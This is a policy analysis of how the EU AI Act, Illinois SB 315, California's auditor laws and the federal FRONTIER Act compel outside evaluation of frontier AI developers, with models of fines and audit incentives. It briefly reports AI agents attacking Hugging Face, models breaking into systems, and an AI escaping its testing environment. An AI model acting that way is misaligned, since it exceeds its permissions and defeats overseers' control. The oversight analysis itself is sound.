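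Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He was right that the Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation, since the Act leaves room for purely internal testing. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign the Code has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept.

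Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to sign only the safety chapter, which requires outside evaluators. xAI said it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Neither company's position had changed by September 2026.

### Whether the rules delay European releases

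Kaplan also argued that the Code would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Google signed the Code but warned that slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could have a similar effect. In the same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. They included the chief executive of Mistral AI, which still signed the Code.

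The argument is plausible because a provider can release a model in the United States as soon as it is ready and release it in Europe later. If outside tests take four weeks and the provider starts them only after finishing its own, European customers may wait four more weeks. A provider unsure of the rules might wait longer or keep the model out of Europe.

However, outside and internal tests can run at the same time, and the provision for a late report is meant to speed up releases. Defenders of the Act say that companies invest more readily when they know the rules. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who said the Act gave innovators "legal certainty while protecting the public interest".

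Past launch delays in the EU are weak evidence against these particular rules. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch but before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Meta had postponed the launch after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its plans to train models on users' posts. The tests the Code requires would probably delay a well-prepared provider by weeks at most, but uncertainty about how the Commission will use its new powers could cause longer delays.

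### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers apply to signatories and refusers alike.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Ask for documents and answers about compliance | It must state the purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
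| Mitigation | Ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Market restriction | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Interim measure | Order urgent steps, including keeping a model off the market | There is a risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of an infringement |
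| Fine | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a provider about its internal tests and safeguards before the Commission requests access to a model. Under Article 93, if a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue about market restrictions or other measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This use of dialogue before compulsion resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of regulatory responses.

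The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission deep access to the models it evaluates. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see from its records what the evaluators are investigating. But the regulation does not mention interviewing employees, which METR can do as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

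The Commission, not the provider, chooses the experts. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. Providers therefore cannot pick a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories could. However, a very strict reading of the independence rule would leave few candidates, because several of the qualified organisations already work with developers.

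These powers may also not reach a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act mainly covers models that a provider puts on the EU market. Signatories to the Code must assess risks throughout a model's development, but they don't have to do the full assessment, including outside tests, until they are about to release it. A company could therefore have a dangerous model for months before it must fully assess it.

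### Fines and the cost of refusing access

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with an annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. New York's fines, by contrast, do not vary with the employer's size.

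The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind when a company is growing fast. If a provider's turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the most it can be fined is €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover. If that provider could gain €60 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing a model early, even the maximum fine wouldn't deter it unless it saw more than a 20% chance of having to pay.

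The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to a model, up to the same limit as for breaking the Act's other rules, so a provider can't count on a smaller fine by refusing. The Commission has to prove only that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to give access, not that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule.

Refusal might still be tempting if an evaluation would lead to a recall. Suppose an evaluation would expose a fault, costing the provider a €300 million fine and €500 million in lost European sales. If the provider refused, it would pay only the €300 million fine, unless the Commission also took the model off the market.

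The Act seems to allow the Commission to have a model withdrawn when its provider refuses an evaluation. It requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. The Commission could also argue that the refusal itself justifies an interim measure. The provider would probably reply that withdrawal is disproportionate when nobody has found a dangerous fault. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide, and their ruling would affect whether a provider with something to hide prefers to refuse.

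### Keeping providers' secrets

Commission officials have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties, even after they leave their jobs. The Act also requires them to protect business secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Appointed experts have the same duty of secrecy and must keep adequate security throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so.

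If the Commission begins proceedings that could lead to a fine, the accused provider may need to see evidence from its competitors. The implementing regulation lets outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the Commission knows in advance, read the full documents, but they may not pass the contents to the provider. Companies use similar "clean teams" in mergers. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside experts.

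A provider that wants to keep something confidential may have to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the provider at least a week to object. These rules address much of the complaint that government inspectors would pass secrets to rivals, though secrets could still be stolen from the Commission's computers.

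### The first requests

For the first year of the new duties, the AI Office relied on talks with providers about their compliance. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach as very cooperative. He saw it first-hand because his firm represents providers in the EU.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests by 26 August.

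The Commission sent some requests to developers of the most advanced models, seeking information about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The requests came weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the safety requests to such incidents. It reports that the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also notes that the Commission had fined Google a total of €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Providers therefore have reason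 to believe the Commission will fine a large American company.

In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. It had not accused any of them of an infringement. No fine, forced withdrawal or compulsory evaluation of a model had been publicly reported by early December.

### What the signatures are worth as evidence

Providers signed the Code a year before the Commission could fine them, but they knew when it could start. The prospect of penalties probably encouraged them to sign, since the promise of lighter scrutiny would have been worth little without a binding law behind it. Bertuzzi reports that the American government went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

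The signatures are weaker evidence of what penalties can achieve than they seem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already used outside evaluators and published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and much of its safety chapter therefore described what they were already doing. Meta faced the same future fines and refused to sign. Because the Act binds all four companies, the choice to sign mainly shows how a company prefers to prove compliance. Meta might still cooperate fully if the Commission asked to test one of its models.

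The replies to the August requests may be better evidence. Arab48 says the requests concerned safety and security, but the number of companies matches the group that Mondaq says had stayed out of the informal talks. If they are the same companies, many providers that ignored an invitation answered a legal request. That would suggest that formal powers can get a response where persuasion has failed, although supplying documents about training data is a much smaller concession than letting inspectors examine a model.

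## Audit laws for frontier developers in the United States

The EU's AI Act leaves room for developers to rely on their own tests, but Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than either state.

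### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. A developer that sells almost nothing, as may be true of Safe Superintelligence, would be exempt however capable its models were.

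Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In the framework, the company must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and controls the risks of using its models internally. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework.

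The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises that two senior managers will approve every release, an auditor can look for two signatures, but an auditor can check little if the company promises only to consider the risks carefully. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less. It can also weaken an existing framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

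The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. The law has no explicit provision for staff interviews or tests of the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue for it.

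Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted version, and the law gives them no clear right to demand the full one. The company and its auditor may therefore be the only people who see the full evidence, much as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

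Companies don't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. However, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an audit that reports a breach gives the state grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These details come from the text that the Illinois Senate passed. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, gives the same maximum fines for the law that Pritzker signed.

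### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in the state without registering with it. The rule covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

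The other bill, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, which the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They may charge the company they assess market rates, provided the amount does not depend on the result.

SB 813 states that no developer needs an audit to operate in California. It instead gives audited developers some help if they are sued over harm from an AI system, because having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

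CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill offered developers much more. Under the first, certification would have been a defence to liability for personal injury or property damage. The next created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove. The final version lets a court decide how much weight to give an audit. This partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' warning about broad liability shields in exchange for shallow audits, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill.

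Newsom followed the bills with an executive order on 18 September. It moved up several of the deadlines and required a state agency, working with outside experts, to recommend by 16 November whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers. The agency also had to consider independent checks of companies' risk assessments and a government-verified way to shut down a frontier model. The order does not itself place anyone inside a company.

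### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets different duties for developers of different sizes. Every developer in the table has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
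|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Has the company obeyed the law and its own framework? | Has the company followed its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
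| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months, besides the yearly audit |
| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The very large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording first, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The department would also receive that opinion and could see the full evidence on request.

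The bill defines adequacy in an unusual way, passing a model if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $20 billion. It would pass if the verifier expected $50 billion in benefits and fail if she expected $15 billion. Two careful verifiers could easily differ by that much, and a company would have a strong incentive to supply generous forecasts of its model's benefits.

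A finding of inadequacy would not automatically keep a model off the market. The department would have to write rules on when a company must correct a fault. It could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a company that defied such an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

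Two features could narrow the bill's reach. The bill lets the department raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Very large developers also would not need a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with capacity for a client, so an administration that disliked the policy could delay it by not licensing any verifiers.

### Whether federal law should override the states

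As introduced, the FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 315 and two other frontier AI laws, from California and New York, as the kind of law the clause was aimed at. Congress could therefore have created a federal audit requirement and blocked the first state one in the same bill.

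Trahan changed her position on the clause on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new summary makes it a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

Illinois's SB 315 already lets the state recognise federal rules that are at least as strict on audits and incident reports and equivalent in how they address catastrophic risk. A developer that follows the recognised rules then counts as complying in Illinois. This would spare companies a second audit while still letting the state object if the federal audit is weak.

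The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president can still veto bills they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

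Democrats may also prefer a different bill. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He would reject federal standards that stop states from going further. Lieu has also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The act shows how hard it is to define an incident in advance. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, but the act excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

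### Why OpenAI supports compulsory audits

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and supports the audit requirement in the federal FRONTIER Act. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers so at a meeting in Washington, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company has not endorsed the rest of the act, which includes the power to suspend a model. On 9 September, Lehane had called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements.

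This is a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 1047 would have imposed other burdens, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, so OpenAI's opposition does not prove that it objected to the audits.

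A wish for one national rule best fits OpenAI's public statements, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI backed SB 315 when no federal law existed to replace it. A company might support a state law to push Congress to act, and Pritzker hoped for something similar. The Daily Herald describes his signature as furthering a state-driven push for a national framework. Trahan's rewrite may provide a better test. If OpenAI keeps supporting the federal audit once it no longer blocks stricter state laws, uniformity was probably not its main reason.

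OpenAI may also want its rivals to face the same requirements. The size thresholds would put the most demanding duties on OpenAI itself and a few companies of similar size, so the aim is unlikely to be to burden small competitors. OpenAI has just admitted outside assessors under an agreement its rivals did not have to match, and it gains more if those large companies are assessed too than if it is assessed alone.

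Protection from lawsuits is a weaker explanation. The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions would give immunity to licensed verifiers but not to developers, though a clean audit could help a developer show that it had been careful. A developer that mainly wanted legal protection would do far better under another Illinois proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). That bill would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report, which would cost less than an audit.

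Public pressure probably affected the timing. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the act, cited an AI system's escape that week from its developer's testing environment. Lehane's statements came within months of the incident. But Pritzker had signed SB 315 about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so support for compulsory audits was already strong enough to pass a law.

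Some people at OpenAI no doubt also worry about the risks. Lehane wrote that the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", which is a reason to want rules that cover every developer. Sincere concern and commercial interest both lead to support for a rule that binds competitors, so the endorsement alone is not evidence for one motive over the other. Support for provisions that would burden OpenAI more than its rivals, or let the government stop a release, would be stronger evidence of concern. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers probably would not take strong enough measures without government intervention.

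### The case against a mandate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for a single national standard in place of state AI laws. It estimates that overriding those laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption by companies. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an audit law that covers only a handful of developers.

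The direct cost of duplicate audits would be small for frontier developers. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. If all 50 states required separate audits at $1 million each, the total would be about 0.1% of that. Conflicting rules would be a more serious burden. One state might require a company to publish information that another lets it withhold, or two auditors might read the same framework differently and recommend incompatible changes.

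CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has also warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". A related worry is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, so a law passed now could lock in weak methods and make companies pay for certificates that provide little evidence of safety. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, was an attempt to avoid this dilemma by making companies disclose their practices first, so that later rules could draw on better evidence. Under SB 315, auditors check compliance with the company's own framework. This limits the damage from an early mistake, because the framework can change as methods improve, but it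 also means the audits may require little of the company.

The Trump administration has generally preferred to let companies police themselves, as they promised in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration can sue a state, but it can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has so far been reluctant to help. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

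Self-policing may make companies more candid with evaluators, as nuclear operators argued when defending INPO's private reports. But INPO had the backing of a government regulator that could close plants, and American frontier developers have no such regulator.

### A fine worth 34 minutes of revenue

The inspection game can help judge whether Illinois's fines are large enough. A developer that would gain *g* from a violation and lose *F* if caught breaks even when the probability of inspection is *g*/(*g* + *F*). Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping an audit that would have revealed something damaging to sales.

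| Gain from skipping the audit | Maximum fine | Probability of inspection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million (first violation) | 98% |
| $50 million | $3 million (later violation) | 94% |
| $1 million | $1 million (first violation) | 50% |
| $1 million | $3 million (later violation) | 25% |

The last two rows describe a developer that only wants to save the auditor's fee. Illinois could easily deter that developer, but a company with something valuable to hide would hardly care about the fine, and that is the company that most needs an audit. At a revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in $3 million in about 34 minutes and $1 million in about 11.

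Illinois could easily notice a missing audit, because the company has to publish the result and the state keeps a list of registered developers. However, under the formula, a developer loses its gain when the state catches it, and SB 315 doesn't provide for that. A company that skipped the audit would pay the fine but could keep its $50 million gain, so it would still profit even if the state caught it every time.

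The attorney general might be able to charge more than one violation, because a company that never hires an auditor also fails to publish a summary and to send the state a report. If a court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million ($1 million for one and $3 million for each of the other two), which is still far below the gain.

Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, a company that went a year without an audit could owe up to $365 million for that violation alone. At the maximum rate, the fines would exceed a $50 million gain from skipping the audit after 50 days. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.4 billion for a company with $47 billion in annual turnover. Either penalty would be hard to treat as a routine expense.

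An auditor may miss hidden faults even when the company allows the audit, but employees who work there every day may notice them, as at Peach Bottom. SB 315 helps somewhat by protecting employees responsible for safety who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Larger developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

### What else a violator could lose

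The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court to order a company to comply. Such an order could matter more than any fine, because a court can hold a company that ignores it in contempt, with penalties that grow until the company obeys. SB 315 has no clause allowing this, and only the Illinois attorney general can sue under it. But it leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state could still use another law, for instance if the company had misled its customers.

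Victims cannot sue under SB 315, but they can bring an ordinary negligence claim if a model harms them. A missing audit would help them argue that the developer was careless, and damages after a serious accident could be hundreds of times larger than the fine. But such a claim requires an accident to happen and the victims to trace the harm to the model. A developer that thinks a disaster is unlikely will therefore give little weight to the threat of a lawsuit.

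Customers could react sooner. Losing buyers who account for about 0.1% of a year's revenue would cost a company the size of Anthropic roughly $50 million, enough to cancel the gain in the example. Banks, hospitals and government departments may have rules against buying from a supplier that is openly breaking the law. The effect would be weaker if every leading developer skipped its audit, since customers could not switch to a leading developer that complied.

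A state can act against a developer without an audit law, as California did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over the loss of control of its agents. The suit had not produced a judgment by early December, but even before a judgment, a company in such a case has to pay lawyers, hand over relevant records and explain the dispute to investors and customers. A court can also compel evidence that a voluntary evaluator would have to request.

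Lawsuits come after something has gone wrong, and they may make companies more cautious about letting in outside evaluators, whose written records could be used in court. SB 315 exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, but that exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering their disclosure. In 2004, baseball players learned that a promise of confidentiality did not bind federal prosecutors.

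### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Both laws prohibit making payment for a compliance audit depend on the result, and bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again next year. Neither law includes the random assignment, centrally paid fees and random rechecks that together made auditors in Gujarat far more accurate.

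Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would not have to do so if the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, so verifiers would have a reason to report the problems they find.

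Suppose a verifier gets a quarter of its income from each of four clients. It would lose 25% of its income if one client left, and all of it if it lost its licence. If a critical report is certain to lose the client, the verifier does better by staying silent unless silence carries a more than 25% chance of losing the licence. The department could make the chance that high only by checking verifiers' work regularly, as the PCAOB does with accountants. The bill allows the department to order a new assessment to check earlier findings, but does not specify how often it must do so.

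Licensed verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without immunity, few qualified organisations might apply, because a small nonprofit could not survive a claim for billions of dollars. But verifiers would not fear the negligence suits that have given accountants a reason to be careful since 1933, so their incentive to be careful would have to come almost entirely from the licence.

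A state could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering SB 315, so it has a way to raise the money. The state would still face the shortage of qualified auditors, and a company might have to open its systems to an organisation it does not trust.

### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal would rely on insurers to check developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that frontier developers should have to carry liability insurance and face stricter liability for the harm their models cause. An insurer would want to inspect a developer before covering it and could charge more if it found poor safeguards. The developer would still pay for the inspection through its premium, but the insurer would risk its own money if it accepted an overly favorable report.

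Nuclear power offers a precedent for using insurance to open a company's records. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to show that they can pay for an accident and has capped their total liability. Operators meet the requirement mostly through private insurance and a shared industry scheme. The insurer NEIL, which covers damage to the plants themselves, made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of coverage. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that would not share its records, and if the law required insurance, that developer could not operate.

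Insurers, however, set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe on which to base an estimate. They might underestimate the cost of one, or concentrate on small, frequent claims, such as those over faulty advice to customers, because they have data on them. A single flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, which makes losses harder to spread than those from car accidents or house fires.

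An insurer also has no reason to care about losses above its policy limit. Suppose better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, saving the public an average of $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer would save only $10 million a year, so it would not offer a discount large enough to persuade a developer to spend $50 million on the safeguards. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters, so that developers pay for the larger risk before such a disaster happens. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how much worse it might have been.

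A higher compulsory limit would bring the insurer's interests closer to the public's, but private insurers might then refuse to offer coverage. If they did, the requirement would in effect ban frontier development unless the government became the insurer. Taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, and the government would have to inspect the developers or hire someone to do it.
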